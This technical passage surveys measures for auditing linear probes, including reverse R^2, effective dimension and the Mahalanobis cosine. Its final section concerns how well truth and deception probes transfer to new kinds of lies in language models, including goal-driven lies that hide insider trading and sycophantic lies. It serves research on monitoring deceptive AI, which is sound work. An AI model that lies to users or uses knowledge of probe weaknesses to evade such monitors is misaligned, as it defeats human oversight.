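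Suppose a representation has 100 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The first two are exact copies of two properties, and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A probe can recover both properties exactly from the first two coordinates, so its forward $R^2$ is 1. But the property-aligned variance is only 2 out of a total of 100, so the reverse score is 0.02. With 998 unrelated coordinates, the reverse score would be 0.002 and the forward $R^2$ would still be 1.

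For a true-or-false label, the reverse score is the label's share of the total variance. In the example of the two flat clouds, it is 1/11, or 0.09. This share also determines how many examples a difference-of-means probe needs to find a stable direction. A probe with a low reverse score can still be repeatable, since at a share of 0.02, about 210 examples give an expected cosine of 0.9 with the true direction.

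The reverse score also depends on how often the property occurs in the data. If only 1% of the statements in the two clouds were false, the score would fall from 0.09 to 0.004, even though the clouds would be just as far apart. Auditors should compare reverse scores only between datasets with the same class balance.

### The ceiling and spectral concentration

A linear image of $r$ independent properties can fill at most $r$ dimensions, and no $r$ dimensions contain more variance than the top $r$ principal components. The spectrum therefore sets a ceiling on the reverse score:

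$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

In the two-cloud example, the maximum for a single property is 9/11, so the truth label reaches 11% of the maximum. Kutluozen and colleagues report this percentage so that networks with different spectra can be compared.

Spectral concentration measures where the property lies in the spectrum. It is the average, over the top $r$ principal components, of the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the properties explains. It is 0 for the two clouds because the top component is unrelated to truth.

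Neither number is safe to interpret alone. In the 100-coordinate example, all the eigenvalues are equal, so the ceiling for two properties is also 0.02, and the properties reach 100% of it while accounting for 2% of the variance. Spectral concentration is undefined there because any two directions could count as the top two. If the unrelated coordinates each had a variance of 0.99, the properties would be the top two components and spectral concentration would be 1, but at 1.01 it would be 0. The reverse score would round to 0.02 in both cases. The eigengap test is useful here because spectral concentration means little unless the sampling error is well below the gap at $k = r$.

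### A simulation with two known properties

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measurements on small networks whose inputs they controlled. They drew points from a square, passed each point's two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to two-layer networks with up to 1,024 units per layer. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the two coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training.

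They expected weight decay to push the coordinates into high-variance directions. To produce an output with a standard deviation of 1, the readout needs a weight of 10 on a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but a weight of only 1 on a direction with a standard deviation of 1. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so the penalty is much smaller for the higher-variance direction.

The table gives the results for the widest networks. The last column is for probes trained on points within 0.8 of the centre of the square and tested on points further out.

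| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Forward $R^2$ on points further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | close to 1 | 1.000 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.892 |

Reverse scores clearly distinguished the three networks, which forward scores could not do. Reverse scores are less informative here when expressed as a percentage of their maximum. The random network's top two components held about 25% of its variance, so its reverse score of 0.2 is roughly 80% of the maximum, a far higher percentage than any pretrained network reached in the later experiments.

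The last column matters most for using the reverse score as a forecast. The network trained without weight decay had a clearly lower reverse score than the one trained with it, but its probe extrapolated nearly as well. Even the random network, with four fifths of its variance unrelated to the coordinates, lost only about a tenth of its forward score, though narrower random networks lost more. The experiment shows that training can change how much of the variance a property accounts for, but not that a low share makes a probe fail.

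### Pretrained vision networks

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The same layouts appear in two visual styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, with 10,000 images in each. The properties are the 12 coordinates that give the positions of the people and animals.

DINOv3-B/16 is a vision transformer that learned from images without labels, and its activations have 768 coordinates. Linear probes recovered the positions with an average forward $R^2$ of 0.88. The reverse score was only 0.18, but that was still higher than the 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. In AquaWorld, the reverse score was 35% of the ceiling for the trained network and 5% for the random one. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained network and 0.03 for the random one.

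The random network's forward score rose from 0.33 to 0.66 when cross-validation chose the probe's penalty, replacing the fixed penalty of the first experiments. Random activations have much less variance, so the fixed penalty had shrunk the probe's weights too far. Reverse scores hardly changed, which is an advantage of measuring in that direction.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training adds variance related to position without making position the main thing the network represents. Their control with raw pixels complicates the first half of that conclusion. When they shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels and probed the pixel values directly, the forward $R^2$ was 0.995, higher than for any network. The reverse score was 0.17, or 42% of the ceiling. DINOv3 therefore has far more position-related variance than a random network, but not clearly more than the input images.

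On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the attributes reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling in two trained networks and 7% to 11% with random weights. The advantage of training therefore appears on these photographs as well as on drawings.

### When random weights score higher

On simpler images, the comparison can come out the other way. dSprites and MPI3D contain pictures of a single object against a plain background, with known properties such as position and size. Trained DINOv3 decoded these properties better than its random version did, but had lower reverse scores:

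| Dataset | Weights | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Ceiling | Forward $R^2$ on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | trained | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| dSprites | random | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| MPI3D | trained | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| MPI3D | random | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

In such pictures, a few properties account for much of the variation between images. A random network whose activations stay close to the pixels will preserve that variation and so get a high reverse score without having learned anything. On MPI3D, dividing each network's score by its ceiling puts the trained network ahead again, at 53% against 42% for the random one. The same correction doesn't put the trained network ahead on dSprites, because the two networks' ceilings are nearly the same.

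For the last column, Kutluozen and colleagues withheld half of the combinations of two properties from the probe's training data, then tested the probe on those combinations. The trained network did better on both datasets. On dSprites, an auditor would have picked the better network by ordinary held-out score but the worse one by reverse score.

Some of these comparisons also depend on how the properties are coded. 3D Shapes is a similar collection in which several properties are hues, which run in a circle. When Kutluozen and colleagues entered each hue as a sine and a cosine, the random version of DINOv3 had a reverse score 0.56 higher than the trained version. When they entered every property as a single number, now including the object's shape, the trained version scored 0.08 higher. For example, suppose a network represents an angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on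 a circle. These activations have a reverse score of 1 when predicted from the sine and cosine, but 0.30 when predicted from $\theta$ itself, running from −180 to 180 degrees. True-or-false labels avoid this problem, since coding them as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1 gives the same score.

### Does the reverse score predict transfer?

SVG-World allows a more demanding test, because a probe trained on one style can be applied to the other. Kutluozen and colleagues did this for several networks, after subtracting each style's mean activation. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true positions in the new style, averaged over both directions of transfer. DINOv3-B/16 appears twice because they used both its summary-token activations and its activations averaged over image patches.

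| Trained network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 | 0.257 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3-B/16, patches | 0.93 | 0.284 | 0.57 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 | 0.169 | 0.48 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 | 0.224 | 0.34 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 | 0.186 | 0.26 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.174 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.325 | 0.27 |

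Across the eight rows, the rank correlation with transfer is 0.01 for the reverse score and 0.16 for the forward score. With so few networks, correlations this close to zero are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7, so the data neither support a useful relation nor rule one out.

The three sizes of DINOv3 make a cleaner comparison because they belong to one model family. The forward score rose from 0.855 in the smallest to 0.914 in the largest, while the reverse score fell by a third and transfer stayed the same. Presumably a larger network represents more things, so position takes up a smaller share of the representation but is no harder to use.

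Reverse scores separated trained from random networks better. Training substantially raised both the reverse score and transfer in five of the six transformers. The exceptions were CLIP and ResNet-50. The random version of CLIP had a reverse score of only 0.02 but transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34). The random version of ResNet-50 had a lower reverse score than the trained one but transferred better (0.46 against 0.27).

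Even the better correlations would be poor for a deployed monitor. Without recalibration, the transferred DINOv3 probe had an $R^2$ of −58.8, because activations in the two styles differ in scale. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the probe's output using labelled images from the new style, the $R^2$ was 0.16 for transfer in one direction between the styles and 0.31 in the other.

### Small variance and importance to the network

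A network can depend on a property even when the reverse score is low, as shown by experiments in which researchers chose what the network had to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of a string of bits: an easy one, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to the figures in a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*.

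Although the hard property accounted for only a small share of the variance, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about it on every input by shifting the activations along its direction, without changing any answer about the easy property. Properties also accounted for less variance if the network learned them later or if they were rarer in the training data. Deception is probably both complicated and rare in training text, so its reverse score is likely to be low even in a network that represents it well.

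In language models, too, directions with little variance can matter a lot to the output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of the 2019 model GPT-2 small. Yet keeping only the top 32 principal components raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29 to 269. Quemy also found that moving the activations a fixed distance along the top variance directions changed the model's predictions about a fifth as much as moving them the same distance along random directions. Part of that difference may arise because a fixed distance is a relatively small change along a direction that varies a lot.

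Extremely low variance can still be a warning sign. In a toy transformer, Emneby and colleagues found that an unpenalised probe decoded the target almost perfectly along directions with a variance of about $10^{-8}$, but changing the activations along those directions barely affected the output. Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the probe predicted those examples better than a ridge probe that did steer the network. But in Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction that steered birth year also had a tiny share of the variance, so no variance threshold could replace changing the activations and checking the output.

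The reverse score may be more useful for comparing a property with its rivals. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on a new label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both predicted it very well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. An auditor who suspects a shortcut, such as the length of a statement, could compute reverse scores for both the shortcut and the intended property. If the shortcut's score is much higher and the training data do not separate the two, the probe will probably learn the shortcut.

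### Language models, superposition and correlated labels

Kutluozen and colleagues expect their measurements to apply unchanged to language models, but did not test any. The way variance is distributed across these models' principal components could make the scores hard to interpret. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one principal component holds about 93% of the variance in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-160M, a small research model, compared with 4% to 5% in untrained copies. In layer 3 the second component holds 0.8%. Any single property unrelated to the first component therefore has a reverse score of at most 0.008, while in an untrained copy it could reach about 0.04. The untrained copy could easily score higher for reasons unrelated to the property.

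Where one takes the activations also matters. In the same model, the largest component's share drops from 64% to 6% when the final normalisation step rescales the activations. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth probe's direction accounted for about 1% of the variance at layer 25, while the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it accounted for 33% to 36%. These figures suggest that truth would score low on spectral concentration, although each describes the variance along one direction and is not a reverse score.

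Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements underrate several kinds of valid encoding. A property that is active on few inputs contributes little variance, and one that lies along a curve, like the angle on a circle, is only partly linear. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and each accounts for a small share of the variance. The probe may also fail in this case, because a network can store concepts as a linear mixture that no linear probe can fully undo (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026).

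A high score can also be misleading if the property is correlated with something else. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, if formatting that always accompanied malicious prompts moved the class means 20 apart instead of 2, the reverse score of the "malicious" label would rise from 0.02% to 2.4%, although the network would not represent malice any more strongly. SVG-World avoids this problem because its designers chose every position independently, but labels on real text are rarely independent of topic or wording.

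*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) handles such correlations by predicting the activations from many features at once, then removing one group of features and measuring how much the unexplained variance rises. In BERT and in speech models, grammatical features explained some variance that word identity did not. For a truth probe, an auditor could predict the activations from topic, length and wording, then add the truth label and report the improvement on held-out statements. No improvement would mean that those other features already explained the variance the label seemed to explain.

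## Class geometry as a warning sign for new tasks

A high reverse score can even be a bad sign. If a network's training classes account for most of the variance in its activations, little variance is left for anything else an auditor might want to probe. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found this pattern when they trained ResNet-50 networks with nine different loss functions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average distance within a class to the average distance overall, which is close to a reverse score for the class labels. With the standard loss, the separation was 0.35, and new probes on the activations identified the model of 60% of the cars in another dataset. With squared error, the separation was 0.85 and new probes identified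 only 15%, although the two kinds of network were about equally accurate on ImageNet.

In another comparison, Kornblith and colleagues varied only the temperature of one of the loss functions. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on the cars fell from 45% to 26%. They describe such networks as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can discard whatever distinguishes one cat from another, but a probe for breeds needs that information.

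In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to use this kind of observation to predict how well a network's activations would support new probes for classes it was not trained on. They used only images of the classes it was trained on.

### Clouds of points and their shadows

The activations for all the images of one class form a cloud of points. Two clouds may be easy to separate in 500 dimensions but overlap when projected onto fewer, just as the shadows of two separate swarms of insects can overlap on a wall. The critical number of dimensions, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number at which a random projection leaves the clouds linearly separable at least half the time. Dividing the number of classes by $N_{\text{crit}}$ gives the manifold capacity, where a "manifold" is a class's cloud with the gaps between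 its points filled in. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, a neuroscience paper, explains that capacity measures how suitable a representation is for learning a classification, not how well the best decoder would do with access to every neuron.

The theory expresses $N_{\text{crit}}$ through three properties of the clouds:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \, D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}.$$

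$P$ is the number of classes. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads out, and the effective radius $R$ is the size of that spread relative to how far the cloud's centre is from the origin. The effective utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1.

For many random projections, the method finds the points in each cloud that matter most for separating the classes, much as a support vector machine depends only on the examples nearest its boundary. $D$, $R$ and $\Psi$ describe the distribution of these anchor points, so they do not weight all points equally.

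For two classes with $D = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, the value of $N_{\text{crit}}$ is $20/(0.9 \times 2)$, or about 11. Halving the dimension lowers it to 5.6, and halving the radius instead lowers it to 4.4.

Low utility means that the network has compressed its classes beyond the point where compression helps to separate them. For example, if the radius shrank to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the formula would give an $N_{\text{crit}}$ of 0.22. This is impossible because a projection needs at least one dimension, so utility must also have dropped, to 0.2 or less.

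Chou and colleagues found that a low effective dimension is a bad sign for new classes, even though it makes the training classes easier to separate. Presumably, the network has kept fewer features that a new probe could use.

They compared their measures with simpler ones, including three that are easy to calculate for the two flat clouds of true and false statements. Each cloud has variances of 9 and 1.

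- The participation ratio is the squared sum of a class's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, here $10^2/(9^2 + 1^2) = 1.2$. It estimates how many directions hold a substantial share of the variance.
- The numerical rank counts the eigenvalues that are at least a thousandth of the largest, here 2. Both this and the participation ratio treat each class separately, whereas RankMe pools all the activations.
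- NC1 measures neural collapse, the tendency of each class to shrink towards a single point late in training. It compares the scatter within classes with the scatter between their means, along the directions in which the means differ, and divides by the number of classes. In the example both variances are 1 along the vertical, so NC1 is 0.5. Smaller values indicate more collapse.

### Networks that look equally good

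For the discovery study, Chou and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each pairing of architecture and optimiser, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on its training images and scored between 88% and 95% on test images. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, or in two cases on shrunken ImageNet photographs. The probes' accuracy differed by tens of percentage points.

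A conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlation between each measure and the accuracy of the new probes for 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and new dataset. The table summarises seven of the 18 measures, all computed on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Measure | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
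| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not reliably predict how good a network's activations were for new classes. For VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, the correlation between the two was −0.96, so the more accurate networks tended to have worse activations for new classes. For ResNet-18 networks trained with AdamW, a different optimiser, the correlation was 0.76.

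The participation ratio did nearly as well as the effective dimension in 14 of the 16 combinations, and slightly better in a few. It failed in the other two, VGG-19 and EfficientNet trained with AdamW, where its correlations were 0.24 and 0.20, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for the effective dimension. Those two cases are the main argument for using the effective dimension, despite its being more complicated. NC1 was even less dependable, since its correlation changed sign in three of the five combinations that used AdamW.

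These correlations are impressive, but they come from easy conditions. Each covers networks of a single architecture that differ only in learning rate, weight decay and seed. Networks with the same learning rate and weight decay are likely to be similar, so the 48 networks in each correlation are closer to 16 independent cases.

### Old and new weights for the same architecture

The second test used pretrained networks from PyTorch, a machine learning library that distributes two sets of weights for many image architectures. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. For 20 architectures, Chou and colleagues used only ImageNet images to predict which set would support better probes on nine other datasets, which covered pets, flowers, food, wildlife, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

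Their rule picks the set of weights with higher effective dimension and higher utility. Both differences must exceed the sum of the two standard errors; otherwise the rule is inconclusive. For one of the smaller RegNet models, the old weights had a higher effective dimension (11.35 against 9.19) and higher utility, so the rule picked them, although their ImageNet accuracy was lower (77.0% against 79.7%). The old weights did better on eight of the nine datasets, by as much as 40% to 23% on aircraft, and worse only on pets.

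Chou and colleagues report that the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in 37.22%. The two percentages appear to have different denominators. The 126 comparisons come from the 14 architectures in the paper's table, and no whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%. However, 67 out of 180 gives 37.22%, and 180 is the number of comparisons for all 20 architectures, including those for which the rule gave no result.

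Recounting from the listed accuracies puts all the rules on the same 14 architectures:

| Rule | Correct out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 | 73% |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 | 32% |
| Always the old weights | 85 | 67% |

(One comparison is a tie, which counts as wrong for every rule. The poster also lists a fifteenth architecture, a ResNeXt, on which the geometric rule got 5 of 9. That would lower its overall share to 72%.)

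The like-for-like count makes ImageNet accuracy look even worse than reported, but ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline. The new weights always have the higher accuracy, so choosing by accuracy means always choosing them. Always choosing the old weights requires no measurement and is right 67% of the time. The geometric rule gets seven more comparisons right than that, all from one architecture, a Wide ResNet. Its effective dimension was higher with the new weights (10.59 against 9.19), so the rule chose them and was right on eight of nine datasets. For the other 13 architectures, the rule always chose the old weights.

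The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the training recipe used for several of the new sets of weights. The recipe lengthened training from 90 passes through the data to 600 and added two techniques that blend pairs of images and their labels. It also added label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that label smoothing on its own raises class separation from 0.35 to 0.42 and lowers the accuracy of new probes on cars from 60% to 55%. A shared recipe could have compressed the classes and harmed the probes in many architectures. This fits the explanation that compression makes probes less accurate, but it means that the 92 confirmations are equivalent to only a few independent ones.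 An auditor who knew how the weights had been trained could have made nearly the same forecasts without computing any geometry.

The choice of measure also seems to matter less here than in the CIFAR-10 study. When Chou and colleagues applied the same procedure to other measures, alone and in pairs, accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, and some did slightly better than effective dimension with utility. The alternatives included the participation ratio, which needs only a covariance matrix for each class. Small differences between these percentages mean little, because each measure yields no verdict for a different set of architectures.

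### Pets and large vision transformers

The pet dataset accounts for 10 of the rule's 34 errors. Kornblith and colleagues noticed the same exception in their experiments and point out that 25 of the dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Compressing the ImageNet classes should help a probe that has to recognise those same classes. Without the pets, the geometric rule is right in 88 of 112 comparisons (79%), while always choosing the old weights is right in 82. Another seven errors concern places, and in each the two sets of weights differed by less than 1.3 percentage points.

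The failures on the two largest vision transformers are more serious. The rule was right on only one of nine datasets for ViT-H and four of nine for ViT-L. Several of the errors were small, but ViT-H was 10 points better on wildlife and 8 points better on aircraft with the weights that the rule rejected. Among the architectures for which the rule chose the old weights, ViT-L had the largest drop in both effective dimension (from 9.56 to 6.49) and utility. Someone who treated a larger drop as a reason for more confidence would therefore have trusted the rule most on ViT-L, where it was wrong on five of nine datasets.

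For these models, "old" and "new" refer to how much of the network was trained on ImageNet, not to an earlier and a later training recipe. According to PyTorch's *vit_h_14* documentation, the old weights come from a network already trained elsewhere, with only a linear classifier fitted on ImageNet. The new weights come from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet with larger images, 518 pixels across instead of 224. This fine-tuning may have added detail useful for telling aircraft or species apart, even while it compressed the ImageNet classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because PyTorch's *vit_b_16* documentation describes the same contrast for the smaller ViT-B, with images 384 pixels across, and the rule was right for that model on seven of nine datasets.

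The vision transformers also show why effective dimension is unsuitable for comparing architectures. ViT-L with its second set of weights had the lowest effective dimension of all the networks in the table. Yet on eight of the nine datasets, all except skin lesions, probes on its activations outperformed probes on every convolutional network.

### Frozen probes, untrained networks and language models

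All these tests measured the accuracy of a new probe trained on labelled examples of the new classes. An auditor may instead need to know whether an existing probe will stay accurate when the data come from a different source. In the study's closest test of this, Chou and colleagues added noise or fog to the CIFAR-10 test images, changed their brightness or reduced their resolution. The classes stayed the same, so they could apply each network's own classifier without retraining it. Ordinary test accuracy best predicted accuracy on the corrupted images, though not for every type of corruption, and the geometric measures did not keep their advantage from the earlier tests.

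This difference makes sense because a new probe can use extra dimensions within each class, while a frozen classifier can only use the directions it already relies on. For the frozen classifier, the extra dimensions don't help and may just add irrelevant variation. The result gives no reason to expect a truth probe from a network with a high effective dimension to work better on negated statements.

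A higher effective dimension does not always mean better probes, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and support poor probes. A search for the highest value could therefore end with a network that has learned nothing, so Chou and colleagues restrict their claim to trained networks of similar accuracy. In an earlier paper, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and varied how much training changed their internal features, as opposed to just the final readout. As the features changed more, the accuracy of new probes on CIFAR-100 first rose and then fell sharply, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version kept improving. A low effective dimension is thus a warning only for networks past the peak in CIFAR-100 probe accuracy, and the measure alone does not show which side of the peak a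 network is on.

None of the networks were language models, and it isn't obvious how to apply the measures to language models. In an image classifier, the clouds correspond to the classes the network learned to separate, which is why a very compressed cloud suggests overspecialisation. A language model instead learns to predict the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. An auditor could compute the effective dimension of a cloud of true statements and a cloud of false ones, but nobody trained the model to sort statements that way. A low value might only mean that the statements resemble one another, as sentences placing cities in countries do.

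Even if the measures did work on language models, the tests so far support using them only to compare two versions of the same architecture. The tests don't establish a threshold for effective dimension, so an auditor with only one version of a model could not tell whether its value was too low.

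## Predicting whether truth and deception probes transfer

Effective dimension describes a whole representation, so every probe trained on that representation gets the same score. To predict whether one particular frozen probe will work on new data, a diagnostic has to use that probe's direction. Researchers have studied this mostly for probes that detect false statements and lies, and these probes often transfer badly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data and 0.67 on new kinds, and more training data sometimes lowered the second figure. Larger models may not help either. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on role-play and tested on a separate benchmark, MASK, had an AUROC of 0.854 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.222 for one with 27 billion.

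### Truth directions of different generality

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how well probes transfer between ten datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. Five of the datasets contain plain statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. Three contain lies that a model told to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading, and the probes worked on most of these. The probes failed on the sycophantic lies and on a dataset with inverted expectations.

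In the inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement defies the user's expectation and counts as a lie. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on plain statements. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe had apparently learned something about plain truth but with the opposite sign. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues, an AUROC below chance does not show that the model has lost the information.

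The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why truth and deception probes transfer to some datasets but not others. It holds that a model contains some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one dataset may combine all three kinds, and its accuracy on held-out examples from that dataset doesn't show how much it relies on each.

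To find the general directions, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The accuracy of the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these general directions, they still found directions that classified one domain well and the rest at close to chance. They also erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one type of truth. Probes for the remaining types still worked on their own type but transferred to only some of the others, as one would expect if some directions work for only a few domains.

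The evidence for fully general directions is weaker than it seems, because a probe trained on ten datasets could add up ten dataset-specific directions and do well on all ten but fail on an eleventh. Testing on a dataset left out of training avoids this problem. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Lies*, using the same Llama model and six other datasets, five of them from a lie-detection benchmark. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the other five, while probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth. So something general does transfer, but less than the joint-training results suggest.

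For a known threat, a probe specific to it may be the better choice. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is optimistic because the probes were chosen after the results were known.

Further training, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat model, can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes for plain truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Transfer results from a base model are therefore a poor substitute for tests on the version that will be deployed.

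### Comparing probes by their scores

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two probes' directions align, predicts transfer poorly, even though probes that detect the same thing might be expected to point in similar directions. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), the correlation between cosine similarity and cross-task AUROC was 0.59, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.35.

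Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. Let $w_A$ be the old probe's weights, $w_B$ the weights of a reference probe trained on labelled target data, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the target activations. Then

$$M(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores, so $M$ is the correlation between the scores. Ordinary cosine similarity has the same formula without $\Sigma$, so it treats all directions as if the activations varied equally along them.

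The ordinary cosine and $M$ can differ widely, as they do for the two flat clouds of true and false statements. The ideal probe there has weights proportional to $(0, 1)$, and a probe with weights $(1, 1)$ has an ordinary cosine of 0.71 with it. But the activations vary much more horizontally than vertically, so most of the variation in the second probe's score is unrelated to truth. $M$ is therefore only 0.43, and the second probe's AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.92 for the ideal probe.

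Two probes can also have a low ordinary cosine but nearly identical scores. If we add a third coordinate that is unrelated to truth and has a standard deviation of 0.01, a probe with weights $(0, 1, 10)$ has an ordinary cosine of only 0.10 with the ideal probe. Their scores are still practically the same, and $M$ exceeds 0.99. Real activations have thousands of such coordinates, which is why the ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of truth datasets, including pairs with excellent transfer. For example, a probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

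In a February 2026 test, $M$ predicted the AUROC on the target with an $R^2$ of 0.98 across all pairs of datasets, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In June, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the test to three models and 24 datasets: the ten truth datasets, six for classifying gender, and eight general language benchmarks on subjects such as sentiment and topic. The $R^2$ ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for $M$ and from 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine.

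They also tried a simplified $\Sigma$ that keeps each coordinate's variance but ignores correlations between coordinates. On the language benchmarks this lowered the $R^2$ from 0.936 to 0.002, so rescaling each coordinate by its own spread isn't enough.

Another advantage of $M$ is that it can differ between the two directions of transfer, because each direction uses the covariance of its own target. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that transfer between instructed and spontaneous lies is not symmetric, which an ordinary cosine cannot express because it is the same in both directions.

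### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

The near-perfect fit has a simple mathematical explanation, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte worked out. Suppose the target has equally many examples of each class. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_w$ the average covariance within a class. The total covariance is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_w + \tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

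For the reference, take the linear probe with the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio on the target. Its weights are $w_B = \Sigma_w^{-1}\delta$, and its ratio $z$ is called the Fisher distance, with $z^2 = \delta^\top\Sigma_w^{-1}\delta$. Now rescale the old probe so that its scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Its class means are then $s$ apart, where $s$ is its signal-to-noise ratio on the target. The three parts of the formula become

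$$w_A^\top\Sigma w_B = s\left(1+\tfrac{z^2}{4}\right), \qquad w_A^\top\Sigma w_A = 1+\tfrac{s^2}{4}, \qquad w_B^\top\Sigma w_B = z^2\left(1+\tfrac{z^2}{4}\right).$$

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

$$M = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} \quad \text{as } z \text{ grows}.$$

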